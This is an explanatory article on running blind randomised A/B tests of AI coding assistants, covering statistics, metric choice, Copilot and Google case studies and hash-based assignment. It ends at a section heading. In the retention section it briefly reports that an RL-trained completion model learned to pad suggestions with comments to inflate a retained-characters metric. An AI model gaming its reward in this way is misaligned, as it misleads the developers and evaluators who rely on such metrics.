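# Blind Randomised A/B Tests of AI Coding Assistants in Production

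## What a blind randomised test of a coding model is

An AI coding assistant is a tool in a programmer's editor or terminal that uses a large language model to propose code, edit files or answer questions. Companies that run these assistants replace the model often, and each time they have to decide whether the new one is better for users. In a blind randomised A/B test, the company randomly assigns developers to the new model or the old one, without letting them know which one they have. After a week or so, it compares how the two groups worked.

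Web companies have tested changes to their sites this way since before coding assistants existed, and the larger ones start over 100 new experimental variants every business day, according to *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022). Two reports describe such tests of coding models in detail. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test on 29,000 Google developers, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes live experiments with 24 candidate models.

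### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company has 10,000 developers using its coding assistant, and its engineers have just finished training a candidate model. A random number generator assigns 5,000 developers to the treatment group, whose requests now go to the candidate, and the other 5,000 to the control group, whose requests still go to the current production model. The editor looks the same to everyone. As the developers do their normal work, the assistant logs each suggestion it displays, how long the suggestion took to appear, and whether the developer accepted or dismissed it. When the test ends, an analyst calculates a few numbers for each developer, such as how many suggestions they accepted in a week, averages each number over each group, and subtracts the control mean from the treatment mean.

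The Copilot experiments follow this outline closely. The teams drew a small fraction of eligible VS Code users at random, split them equally between the conditions, and ran most experiments for at least seven days. The groups differed only in the change under test, which could be to the model or to the client, the part of the editor that controls when to call the model and how to display its answer.

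### Why chance has to do the assigning

Each developer in the test could spend the week with either the candidate or the production model, but the company can observe only one of the two outcomes. It wants to know the difference between them, averaged over all developers, which statisticians call the average treatment effect. If the company assigns developers to the models at random, the difference between the group means estimates this effect, as *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) explains. Random assignment is unrelated to skill, seniority, programming language or deadlines, so the groups differ only by chance in these respects and in any that nobody recorded. The analyst can calculate how large these chance differences are likely to be. Apart from them, according to *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), the change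 to the product is the only explanation for a difference in outcomes.

Giving everyone the new model on Monday and comparing that week with the week before is simpler than running a randomised test, but it can't separate the model's effect from other changes between the two weeks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) counted the pull requests (proposed code changes that someone must merge into a project) that developers opened on GitHub around six releases of new Claude models. Developers who switched to the new model opened fewer in the week after the release, but so did developers who stayed on another model. Looking only at the developers who switched would have meant wrongly attributing the drop to the new model.

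Comparing volunteers with everyone else fails for a different reason, which is that the two groups already differ. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined which Microsoft engineers chose to try Copilot CLI, a command-line assistant. Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. The odds were 83% higher for engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on 60 or more days in the previous quarter than for those who had not used it. A naive comparison would credit the tool with output that these engineers were already producing. The bias can also run the other way. Hua points out that if developers save their hardest tasks for the strongest model, that model will look less productive than it is. Analysts can adjust for differences they have measured,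 but random assignment also deals with unmeasured ones.

### Reading the difference

Suppose the 5,000 control developers accepted 50 suggestions each on average, and the 5,000 treatment developers 52. The estimated average effect is 2 suggestions, a relative change of +4%. Developers vary a great deal, though, and another random split of the same people would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much. If the standard deviation between developers is 40 in both groups, it comes to

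√(40²/5,000 + 40²/5,000) = 0.8 suggestions.

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 2 ± 1.6, or about 0.4 to 3.6. If the company repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When zero lies outside the interval, analysts call the result statistically significant at the 5% level. The interval calculation assumes that the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution, and *t-Testing the Waters* (2025) stresses that the meaning of both intervals and p-values depends heavily on it. The assumption is usually safe with thousands of developers, but less so when a handful of very heavy users dominate the average.

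The p-value, another summary of the same evidence, is the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one if the two models had the same effect and the statistical assumptions held. In the example, the estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so p is about 0.012.

A test can give a false positive, finding a significant difference between models that are equally good, or a false negative, missing a real difference. Small tests are prone to false negatives. With 500 developers in each group instead of 5,000, the same 2-suggestion difference would have a standard error of 2.5 and an interval from −3 to +7. The company would learn very little from such a wide interval, and could not conclude that the models are equal.

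Kohavi and colleagues show that the chance that a finding is false depends on how often candidates are truly better, as well as on the p-value. Many people, including some vendors of testing software, wrongly take a p-value of 0.05 to mean a 5% chance that the finding is false. Suppose one candidate in ten is truly better and the rest make no difference. Out of 1,000 tests, 100 involve a real improvement. Tests with 80% power detect 80% of real improvements, so they will find 80. Of the 900 candidates that make no difference, 2.5%, or 22 to 23, will appear significantly better by chance. More than one apparent win in five is therefore false. The proportion is higher in small tests. One published web experiment reported a 337% rise in conversions, from 3 of 82 visitors to 12 of 75, with p = 0.009. Kohavi and colleagues put the risk that this finding was false at 63%, even on a generous assumption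 about how often such changes work.

### Three questions that sound alike

A blind randomised test of two coding models shows whether one is better than the other for people who already use AI. It doesn't show whether either is better than no assistant, even if the candidate model raises accepted suggestions by 4% over the production model. To find that out, researchers have to withhold AI from some people or some tasks, as METR (2026) did, and they then face developers who refuse to work without it. A comparison of two models avoids that problem because everyone keeps an assistant.

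Benchmark scores are a separate matter again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as running the model's code against tests or asking another model to judge it. It is cheap to run, a team can repeat it every day, and no customer has to use a bad model in the meantime. If benchmark scores reliably predicted what happens in live use, there would be little reason to experiment on working developers.

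### Why benchmarks do not settle it

Developers react to more than the correctness of the code. A correct suggestion can still arrive too late or interrupt someone who is thinking. Their reactions also depend on the client. When the Copilot teams kept the model fixed but stopped showing users suggestions they had already ignored in another form, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. Both set-ups would get the same score on a benchmark of the model alone.

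Benchmarks also give conflicting results. Google's customised Gemini scored 5% higher than ordinary Gemini on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues to resolve. On the Aider benchmark, it scored 13% higher with one edit format and 6% lower with another. Kini and colleagues found that measures based on running the code often failed to capture how satisfied developers were, so they added live usage data to their evaluation.

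The Copilot report allows a more direct check because its teams had offline and live results for the same models. They stopped the experiments for four of the 24 candidates early and compared the offline and live results for the other 20. Phase 1 of the project merged two models that suggest edits near and far from the cursor, and Phase 2 added ordinary code completion. Because the phases had different controls, the teams calculated correlations within each phase, using 8 to 10 experiments in nearly every case. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where +1 means that the candidates rank in the same order on both measures, −1 means that they rank in opposite orders, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

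| Offline measure | Live measure (change from control) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests: score on replayed editing sessions | Suggestions shown | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Simulation Tests: same score | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval: accuracy at filling in several missing lines | Accepted characters still present after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Output View Kind: number of responses with no edit | Accepted characters still present after 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
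| Pseudo-Online Evaluation: ratio of suggestions a judge model accepts to those it rejects | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |

None of the associations the teams show is significant at the 0.05 level after they adjust for the number of pairs tested. Candidates with better scores on the Simulation Tests tended to have more of their suggestions dismissed. The teams think this benchmark partly measures how often a model makes a suggestion at all. But the Pseudo-Online Evaluation, which they built to predict live results, has associations in the expected direction in both phases.

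Eight or ten experiments are too few to show much about how well a benchmark predicts live results. With ten, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant even if it is the only one tested, and with eight about 0.74, so a moderately useful benchmark would usually fail. For the Pseudo-Online ratio and dismissals, the 95% interval runs from −0.95 to −0.09 in Phase 1 and from −0.92 to +0.34 in Phase 2. The Phase 2 interval is consistent with both an excellent predictor and a useless one. The correlations are probably also pulled towards zero because candidates mostly reached the live stage by doing well offline, which excluded the poor models that would have widened the range of scores, and because every live result has its own sampling error. These results therefore don't show that the benchmarks contain no information, but the Copilot teams don't have good enough evidence to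 replace the live test with an offline ranking.

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) assembled 489 offline and live comparisons from 27 experiments on a Meta chat assistant, with user engagement as the outcome. They fitted a formula that predicts the live effect from offline signals, froze it, and applied it to 113 later comparisons. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of real effects it detected, was 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the raw offline score. The raw score also gave the wrong direction 31 times, while the formula never did. Most of the gain came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers. When candidate and control belonged to the same tier, as they usually do when a team refines its own model, F1 was 66.7% for the formula and 63.0% for the raw score, too close to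 separate. Li and colleagues use the formula to choose which candidates to test, and still rely on randomised experiments for launch decisions.

Whether an offline result carries over to production also depends on the measure. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks AI code-review tools both on 50 pull requests annotated by experts and on what developers do with the tools' comments in practice. The two rankings agree fairly well on precision, the share of a tool's comments that are worth making (rank correlation 0.69), but hardly at all on F1, which also counts the problems a tool misses (−0.05).

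### Where the live test comes in the sequence

Companies use benchmarks to decide which models to test live. GitHub said in 2025 that it tests new models for Copilot's edit suggestions offline, then has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them internally (dogfooding), then runs an A/B experiment on a small percentage of real requests. Each stage costs more than the one before and exposes more people to a model that may be poor, so it makes sense to discard weak candidates early.

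By 2026 the routine had more steps. The Copilot teams saved a version of the model every 100 training steps and ran it on 19 hand-picked cases. They tested promising versions on four larger benchmarks, gave the best of those to colleagues for daily use and human evaluation, and put the ones that passed into live experiments. The two phases took 223 training runs to produce the 24 live candidates. If no candidate was good enough, the teams went back to an earlier step, sometimes as far as the training data.

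Earlier stages can catch faults that the live test misses. During Phase 1, colleagues trying out the model noticed that it sometimes wrote the correct line in the wrong place, often one or a few lines away from where it belonged. Neither the benchmarks of the time nor the live experiments had revealed this, and the teams created the 19-case check to catch such faults. Some companies also run a small release before the full experiment. *Experimentation in Generative AI*, by Akinci and Chiu, describes releases at Microsoft to sometimes only a few thousand samples of traffic. Microsoft uses these to find errors and slow responses, but they are too small to base a shipping decision on.

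Offline and production results sometimes agree. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports on a Meta tool that drafts fixes in response to code reviewers' comments. Two fine-tuned models did well offline and then beat GPT-4o in production, raising the share of actionable comments for which developers applied the draft by 5.6 and 9.2 percentage points. But the results often disagree. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and found none strong enough to replace the model it had released in May. A candidate that falls short of that bar may still have some effect, but the record suggests that assuming one real improvement in ten candidates, as in the false-positive example, is not especially pessimistic.

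## Choosing what to compare and how to measure success

Before a company assigns developers to groups, it has to decide exactly what each group will get. Naming the model isn't enough, because what developers see also depends on the prompt, how quickly the servers answer, and the client's rules for when and how to display suggestions. Changing any of these can shift the results as much as changing the model does.

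### Specifying the treatment

A usable description of the treatment specifies the exact model version, the prompt (including the surrounding code that the client sends), the client settings, and the serving set-up (the hardware, caches and load that determine speed). The control needs an equally detailed description, and the treatment and control should differ only where the team intends.

Changing the prompt alone can affect the results of a test. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment on Google's code completion with more than 2,500 developers per group. The treatment group got a new method of choosing which code snippets to put in the prompt. The acceptance rate rose by 5%, but the prompts were longer, so median latency rose by 46% and developers saw 5% fewer suggestions. A team that gave its candidate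 model a richer prompt than the control would wrongly attribute such effects to the model.

Serving speed can affect the results just as much. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's completion tool, which drops a suggestion if the developer types another character before it arrives. Engineers made the same model run more efficiently on its processors, cutting median generation time by 29%. Developers then saw 26% more suggestions and accepted 17% more. A candidate could get a similar boost from running on lightly loaded machines while the control carries the whole company's traffic, then lose it at launch. If the candidate is faster because it is smaller, though, the speed will last and should count as part of the treatment.

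Shared infrastructure can also bias the comparison. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* warns that the size of a cache, and whether the two groups share it, can skew a comparison of response times. It also advises against sharing components of a learned model between the groups, because an update driven by the treatment improves the control too. With a coding assistant, this could happen if the company kept retraining the control model on the candidate's suggestions that developers had accepted.

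An error that affects both groups is harder to notice. Microsoft describes a test of a small design change on its news page. A configuration mistake removed the search box for both the treatment and control groups. Users were much less satisfied, but the two groups' results looked the same. The team found the mistake only by comparing them with a third group, a "standard control" of ordinary production users who ran none of the experiment's code. A coding-assistant team that builds a special control for its test can add a standard control to catch such errors.

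The product may also change during the test. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) reports a live study in which an upgrade partway through replaced the default mix of a fast model and a larger one with a single newer model. An upgrade that reaches both groups at once does not favour either, but the overall result then averages the effect over two different products. It is better to freeze the configuration, or at least to record the date of the change and report the two periods separately.

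### The Copilot programme

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* shows how much the client can matter. For inline suggestions, Copilot originally used one model to complete code at the cursor, another to propose edits nearby, and a third to find edits further away. The client called them in a fixed sequence, sometimes making four calls before displaying anything. Phase 1 merged the two editing models and used the original three-model system as its control. Phase 2 added completion to the merged model, and its control was the Phase 1 model plus the separate completion model. The controls, users and dates differed, so the teams do not multiply the two phases' results to get a total improvement over the original system.

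They tested the final Phase 2 model against that control twice, once on its own and once with four changes to the client. The table gives relative changes in percent, each with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

| Metric | New model only | New model with four client changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown per user | +7.73 ± 6.85 | +4.78 ± 6.22 |
| Suggestions accepted per user | +2.92 ± 7.50 | +4.43 ± 7.41 |
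| Suggestions dismissed per user | +12.24 ± 12.20 | −10.06 ± 9.85 |
| Accepted and retained characters (ARC), 30 seconds | −13.27 ± 7.45 | −3.25 ± 5.67 |
| ARC, 5 minutes | −11.56 ± 7.83 | −2.42 ± 6.00 |
| Time to display | −10.82 ± 1.59 | −11.00 ± 1.12 |

The model looks faster but worse in the left-hand column, where developers dismissed more of its suggestions and kept less of its code. With the client changes, dismissals fell and the change in ARC was no longer significant.

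The dismissal figures are weak evidence by themselves. Neither the 10.06% fall (p = 0.045) nor the 12.24% rise (p = 0.049) is significant after correction for the 12 metrics the teams report, although the ARC losses in the model-only test are. But a further experiment supports the conclusion about the client. It tested one of the four changes, which was to stop repeating ignored suggestions, and as noted earlier, this cut dismissals by 22.4%. The experiment used the same treatment group and period as the right-hand column, so the new model with the other three changes must have had about 0.899 / 0.776 = 1.16 times the control's dismissals. This estimate is rough, but it agrees with the model-only test and suggests that the model increased dismissals and the client change more than offset the increase.

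One of the other three changes concerned speculative decoding, in which the client supplies a guess at how the response will begin and the model checks the guess instead of generating those words one at a time. Going back to the guess designed for the Phase 1 model made suggestions 11.44% slower to appear and cut acceptances by 7.87%. Another change let the client display the first part of a suggestion while the rest was still arriving, and removing it cut acceptances by 10.22%. The last, a new way of drawing edits on the screen, had no significant effect on any metric. None of the four changed ARC significantly on its own, so it is unclear which of them, if any, closed the ARC gap.

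A model-only test can put the new model at a disadvantage, because the team has tuned the client to the old one. Testing model and client together avoids this but can't show which one caused the result. Microsoft advises breaking a complex change into simple ones, each with its own hypothesis, and the Copilot experiments largely did that. A company with enough users for only one test should compare the complete system it intends to launch with the one it now runs, and attribute the result to the system as a whole.

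### What the metrics count

Most metrics in these tests are ratios, and a ratio can rise because its denominator fell. The table lists the metric definitions used in the two main reports.

| Metric | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Shown, accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions (Copilot) | Suggestions over the whole experiment; "ignored" means neither accepted nor dismissed | Users |
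| ARC (Copilot) | Accepted characters that the user had not reverted after 30 seconds or 5 minutes, up to 35,000 per user | Users |
| Recurring engagement (Copilot) | Users who accepted suggestions on at least two different days | Users |
| Time to display (Copilot) | Delay between the trigger and the suggestion's appearance | Suggestions displayed to each user, then users |
| Output tokens (Copilot) | Tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) per response | Each user's responses, then users |
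| Hunk acceptance rate (Google) | Contiguous blocks of model-written code that developers accepted | Blocks the model generated |
| Code survival rate (Google) | Accepted code still present in the final submission | Accepted code |
| Conversational iterations (Google) | Iterations between developer and agent | Turns |
| Code submission (Google) | Submitted changes that used the agent | Not stated |

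### Acceptance

Companies define the acceptance rate differently. Tabachnyk and colleagues divide accepted suggestions by accepted plus rejected ones, and count a rejection only if the suggestion was visible for at least 750 milliseconds. Dunay and colleagues divide by all suggestions displayed for more than 750 milliseconds. The threshold excludes suggestions that appeared while the developer was typing and disappeared before anyone could read them. Without it, a faster model would show more of these suggestions and have a lower acceptance rate as a result. Because the definitions differ, published acceptance rates are seldom comparable across companies, although within one test the same definition applies to both groups.

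The easiest way to raise an acceptance rate is to show fewer suggestions. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) kept the same language model but added a filter to code completion in JetBrains editors that hides suggestions the developer will probably reject. The acceptance rate rose by 47% in Java, 33% in Python and 48% in Kotlin, while the share of code that came from completion fell by 10%, 14% and 14% respectively. None of the falls was statistically significant, but the groups had only 62 to 151 users each, too few to rule out a real loss. Developers may well have preferred seeing fewer suggestions, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether they also got less out of the tool.

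GitHub published three sets of rates for releases of its next-edit model in 2025, each from an A/B test against the model then in production. The November release had a shown rate 24.5% lower and an acceptance rate 26.5% higher. If the shown rate is per opportunity and the acceptance rate is per suggestion shown, then for the same number of opportunities the new model had

0.755 × 1.265 = 0.955

times as many accepted suggestions as the old one, a fall of about 4.5%. The last two columns below repeat the calculation for all three releases and for suggestions that developers hid.

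| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied accepted suggestions | Implied hidden suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% | −2.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% | −35.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% | −43.8% |

The May and November releases had larger gains in acceptance rate than April's, but on this reading only April's led developers to accept more suggestions. The other two left acceptances roughly unchanged and removed many unwanted suggestions. That may be what users needed, since GitHub made the May model offer fewer suggestions after developers complained of too many. However, GitHub doesn't state its denominators. If its acceptance rate is per opportunity, acceptances rose by 26.5% in November, and the published figures don't show which reading is right.

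The result also depends on whether an analyst pools everyone's suggestions or averages over developers. Suppose one developer accepts 200 of 1,000 suggestions and another accepts 5 of 10. The pooled acceptance rate is 205 / 1,010, or 20%, while the average of the two developers' rates is 35%. The pooled rate mostly describes heavy users, while the average counts both developers equally even though one saw 100 times as many suggestions. Either is defensible, but the team has to pick one before it sees the results.

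Dismissals have the same denominator problem. In the Copilot experiment with the client changes, users dismissed 5.29% of the edits shown as rewrites or insertions rather than as grey "ghost" text, down from 6.89%. But dismissals of these edits per user rose, because the new system showed more of them. Dismissals also miss much of the annoyance. De Moor and colleagues count a cancellation only when the developer presses escape, clicks or moves the cursor, so typing straight through an unwanted suggestion doesn't count.

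### Retention and survival

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains why the company stopped relying on acceptance rates. GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well.

ARC counts volume, so it has the opposite bias. Longer suggestions raise it even if developers keep the same fraction of each one. GitHub found that an early version of its completion model, trained by reinforcement learning, had learned to write longer completions padded with comments, and had to add a penalty for them. In the same post, GitHub describes a 20% rise in ARC as more of each suggestion staying in the final code. But the later Copilot report defines ARC as a total per user, measured at most five minutes after acceptance, so the rise is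 weak evidence about either the fraction kept or the final code.

The Copilot teams cap each user's ARC at 35,000 characters per retention window before averaging, because a few developers accept enormous amounts of text. If 5,000 developers average 2,000 characters each, adding one who accepts 2 million, perhaps by having the model fill in long tables of test data, raises the group mean by about 400 characters, or 20%. That is far more than any plausible difference between two models. With the cap, the same person raises the mean by about 7 characters. However, the capped metric can't detect a change among people already above the cap, so a candidate model that helped only those users would appear to have no effect.

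Google's survival rate tracks the code for longer, up to the final submission. Kini and colleagues found it 16.8% higher for the customised model. The rate's denominator is accepted code, and the model influences how much code developers accept. Suppose developers accept 1,000 lines from one model and submit 600 of them, and accept 500 from another and submit 400. Survival rises from 60% to 80%, while the amount of surviving code falls by a third. A survival rate should therefore always appear next to the amount accepted. The rate also depends on the length of the follow-up. For Smart Paste, a Google feature that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, about 58% of the generated characters remained after 30 minutes, and a check after 30 seconds would presumably have found more.

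Some companies measure accepted code as a share of all the code a developer writes. Google's "fraction of code written by ML" is the number of accepted characters divided by the sum of typed, pasted and accepted characters, excluding very large pastes. In March 2025 it was 28.7%. For the same developers in the same four weeks, excluding all pasted text raised it to 70.6%. This implies that pasted text made up nearly three fifths of the characters in the original denominator.

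### Turns, speed and tokens

Accepted suggestions are a less natural unit when developers talk to an agent (a model that plans, edits several files and runs tests by itself), and companies count exchanges instead. Kini and colleagues report 23.1% fewer iterations per turn with the customised model, and interpret this as developers needing fewer exchanges to get what they wanted. "Iterations per turn" could also refer to the steps an agent takes internally before it replies, in which case it would measure efficiency more than satisfaction.

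Even an accurate count of messages is ambiguous. Developers may send fewer because the first answer was right or because they gave up and wrote the code themselves. They may send more because they are correcting mistakes or because they trust the agent with a bigger job. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* partly addresses this by using a language model to flag follow-up messages that ask for a correction. The model will make errors, so a team should check a sample by hand, separately for each group in case the errors differ between the two agents. The flags also miss developers who leave without complaining, which is a reason to track completed tasks too.

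Time to display measures latency only for suggestions that appeared. If the slowest answers arrive after the developer has continued typing, they drop out of the average, so a server fault that delays them further can leave the average unchanged or even improve it. A team can detect this problem by tracking the number of suggestions shown. Averages and medians also don't show what happens to the slowest requests. In Google's prompt experiment, median latency rose by 46%, while the 90th percentile, the time that one request in ten exceeds, rose by 10%. For agents, whose tasks take minutes, the share of tasks finishing within a fixed time limit is often easier to interpret. An agent can finish sooner by doing less, so a team should also check whether the work was acceptable when turns get shorter.

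Showing suggestions faster isn't always better for the user. Copilot's client waits 200 milliseconds before it displays a suggestion from its cache, because one that appears instantly can interrupt typing. When the teams tested removing the delay, suggestions appeared 8.9% sooner on average, but no measure of quality improved significantly, so they kept the delay.

Token counts are a proxy for cost. Copilot's metric is tokens per response, so it misses changes in the number of responses. The 20.98% rise in output tokens in Phase 2 is also not a like-for-like comparison, because the new model writes the completions that a separate model writes in the control group, and the metric leaves that separate model out. What a company pays depends on the number of requests as well as their length, and the number of requests is hard to predict. de Moor and colleagues set a second classifier to block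 about 20% of completion requests before they reached the model. Completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because developers changed how they worked and created more occasions for a suggestion. A team that cares about cost should measure the total computing cost per developer directly.

### Submitted changes and repeat use

Google also counts submitted code changes that used the agent, and found 11–14% more of them in the treatment group. A submitted change is closer to finished work than an accepted suggestion, but the count can rise because developers use the agent for changes they would have made anyway. Counting all submitted changes avoids that problem. Tabachnyk and colleagues use changes submitted per developer per month as one of Google's productivity measures, and treat acceptance rates and the fraction of code written by ML only as proxies. However, the total also rises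 if people split the same work into smaller changes, and a one-week test records few changes per person. A later section covers whether more accepted code leads to more finished work.

Repeat use shows whether developers come back to the tool. Copilot's recurring engagement metric counts people who accepted suggestions on at least two days, so a two-week experiment gives people more chances to qualify than a five-day one. It only detects changes among occasional users, because people who already use the assistant daily are counted either way. The design-agent study adds up the number of users who complete a task each day, so a hundred people who came once produce the same total as ten who came on ten days.

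### Target and guardrail metrics

Any single metric can mislead, so teams choose in advance a target metric, which the change should improve, and a few guardrail metrics, which must not get worse. A good guardrail detects when the target has improved without the tool becoming more useful. Google's target for code completion was the fraction of code written by ML. A team can raise that fraction by flooding developers with suggestions, so Google used the acceptance rate as a check on quality and annoyance. In the JetBrains filter experiment, the acceptance rate would be the target and the share of completed code the guardrail, because a tool can raise its acceptance rate by rarely making suggestions.

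In Phase 1 of the Copilot programme, the teams expected the merged model to reduce time to display, time to produce a response, and output tokens. They used accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions, ARC, and recurring engagement as guardrails, in case the model became faster by suggesting less useful code. A candidate had to achieve its intended improvement with no statistically significant regression in any guardrail. The teams treated this as necessary but not sufficient, and also considered the width of the confidence intervals and what colleagues noticed when using the model.

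Some metrics, such as latency, can be either a cause of changes in the target metric or a guardrail. Google's longer prompt slowed the median response by 46%, yet acceptance rose by 5% and the fraction of code written by ML by 11%. A strict limit on latency would have blocked a change that seems to have helped developers. If latency matters only because it affects acceptance, the target metric already includes its effect. It needs a separate limit if it matters for its own sake, perhaps because the company has promised customers a response time.

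The decision rule depends on the company's goal. If the goal is a better assistant, the target is a measure of quality, and the company ships the new version only if the confidence interval for the change in the target lies above zero and the guardrails hold. A small, noisy test will usually fail to show an improvement, so the company will keep its current assistant.

When the aim is the same quality at lower cost, that safeguard disappears. The target becomes cost or speed, which a test can measure precisely, and the quality metrics become the guardrails. If the rule only requires that no guardrail gets significantly worse, a noisier test is easier to pass, and almost any cheap model would pass one with very few developers. In Phase 1, output tokens fell by 58.93% ± 1.54, while dismissals changed by +16.00% ± 19.10 and accepted suggestions by −2.63% ± 9.35. Neither guardrail got significantly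 worse, but the intervals include a 35% rise in dismissals and a 12% fall in acceptances. The Copilot teams acknowledge that a non-significant result does not establish equality. A company replacing a model to save money should set the largest loss it would tolerate, such as 5% of accepted suggestions, and ship the new model only if the interval excludes a larger one. This is a non-inferiority test, and it generally needs many more developers than a test that only checks for significant regressions.

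### A plan to fix before launch

Someone who wants the candidate to win can usually find a number in its favour after the fact by choosing among a dozen metrics, several denominators and several caps. A written plan, dated before the first developer is assigned, removes most of that freedom. Microsoft asks for a hypothesis that the chosen metrics could prove wrong, a unit of randomisation suited to the product, and enough traffic to detect the expected effect. The template below adds what a model comparison needs, with entries for an imaginary company that wants a better completion model.

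| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The candidate's better use of project files will raise the number of suggestions each developer accepts. |
| Treatment | Candidate version 12, current prompt, current client version and settings, same type of server and same cache rules as the control. |
| Control | Production version 11 on an equal share of separate servers; a third group stays on the untouched production system. |
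| Participants and unit | All developers who used the assistant in the past four weeks, randomised individually. |
| Target metric | Accepted suggestions per assigned developer over the whole window, counting developers who accept none as zero. |
| Guardrails and limits | Dismissals per developer: no more than 5% higher. ARC at 5 minutes, capped at 35,000 characters: no more than 5% lower. 90th-percentile time to display: no more than 50 milliseconds longer. |
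| Size and window | Number of developers and dates, with the power calculation attached. |
| Decision rule | Ship if the 95% interval for the target is above zero and the interval for each guardrail excludes a loss beyond its limit. Otherwise keep version 11. |
| Early stopping | Stop for errors, security faults or a severe slowdown, on thresholds written here. Do not stop early for good results. |
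| Changes during the test | No client or prompt updates to either group. If one is unavoidable, log the date and report the periods separately. |

A company replacing its model to save money would make computing cost per developer the target and move accepted suggestions to the guardrails, with their own limit. The limits are business judgements that can't be derived statistically, and they are much easier to agree on while nobody knows which model is ahead.

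## Assigning developers to treatment and control

Once the company has a plan, it has to form two groups of developers and keep them separate until the test ends. The steps are:

1. Define who is eligible, using only facts recorded before the test.
2. Draw a random sample of the eligible developers, or take all of them.
3. Assign each one at random to treatment or control.
4. Keep each developer in the same group in every session and on every machine.
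5. Log when each developer first reaches the part of the product under test.
6. Check the group sizes against the intended split before looking at any results.

The first step limits eligibility to facts recorded before assignment because the model can influence anything recorded later. If the company included only developers who used the assistant on at least three days of the test week, more people would qualify in the group with the better model, and the extra ones would mostly be light users who lower that group's average. Eligibility also determines whom the result applies to. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a test at Alibaba of an AI assistant for customer-service agents with less than a year's tenure, and the result may not hold for experienced agents. The Copilot teams drew a new independent sample of eligible users for every experiment, so no group stayed together from one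 candidate model to the next.

### Assignment by hashing

Most large experimentation systems calculate each developer's group from the developer's identifier. They use a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any text into a number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, so the assignment persists without anyone storing it, as *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) points out. A company could instead draw a random number for each developer and store it, but then its servers would have to look the number up whenever a request arrived.

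Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022), in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe the method used at the online retailer Wish. Applied to a coding assistant, it could work like this:

1. Join the experiment's identifier to the developer's, giving a text such as "model-test-12.dev-48213".
2. Hash the text to get a very large whole number.
3. Divide by 10,000 and keep the remainder, say 4217.
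4. Use the first two digits, 42, to decide whether the developer takes part. If half of the eligible developers should, values from 00 to 49 are in.
5. Use the last two digits, 17, to choose the group. For an equal split, 00 to 49 means control and 50 to 99 means treatment, so this developer is in the control group.

Because separate digits decide whether a developer participates and which group they join, the company can start small and expand without moving anyone between groups. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* used a similar method with 1,000 buckets of users, giving each group 1% of users for four days and then 10%.

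The experiment's identifier in step 1 acts as a salt, a piece of text that gives the same developer a different hash in each experiment. Suppose the company is also testing a new editor menu. If both tests hashed the developer's identifier alone, everyone with the candidate model would also have the new menu, and nobody could separate the two effects. With different salts, about half of each model group gets the new menu, so on average the menu affects both groups equally. Consecutive tests also need different salts, because otherwise the developers who had a bad model last month would all be in the treatment group again this month, perhaps still distrustful of the assistant.

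Facebook's PlanOut system, described in *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014), adds a second salt for each variable within an experiment. A team could use this to randomise the model and the prompt independently in one test.

A salt only works if the hash function is good enough. Wish originally used the FNV hash function, which produced assignments in one experiment that were correlated with those in another. The test statistic should be around 1 when two experiments have independent assignments. Li, Jamkhande and colleagues measured 65,883 with the original method and 13,366 after redesigning the method but keeping FNV. Replacing FNV with MD5, another standard hash function, reduced the statistic to 0.44.

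An account or employee number is a safer identifier to hash than a device ID or browser cookie. Many programmers work on both a laptop and a remote machine, so hashing a device ID could give one person both models. Microsoft warns that cookies are unsuitable for long tests because users who clear them may land in the other group. Some developers switch groups even when assigned by account or employee number, as the next section discusses.

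### Google's AutoCommenter test

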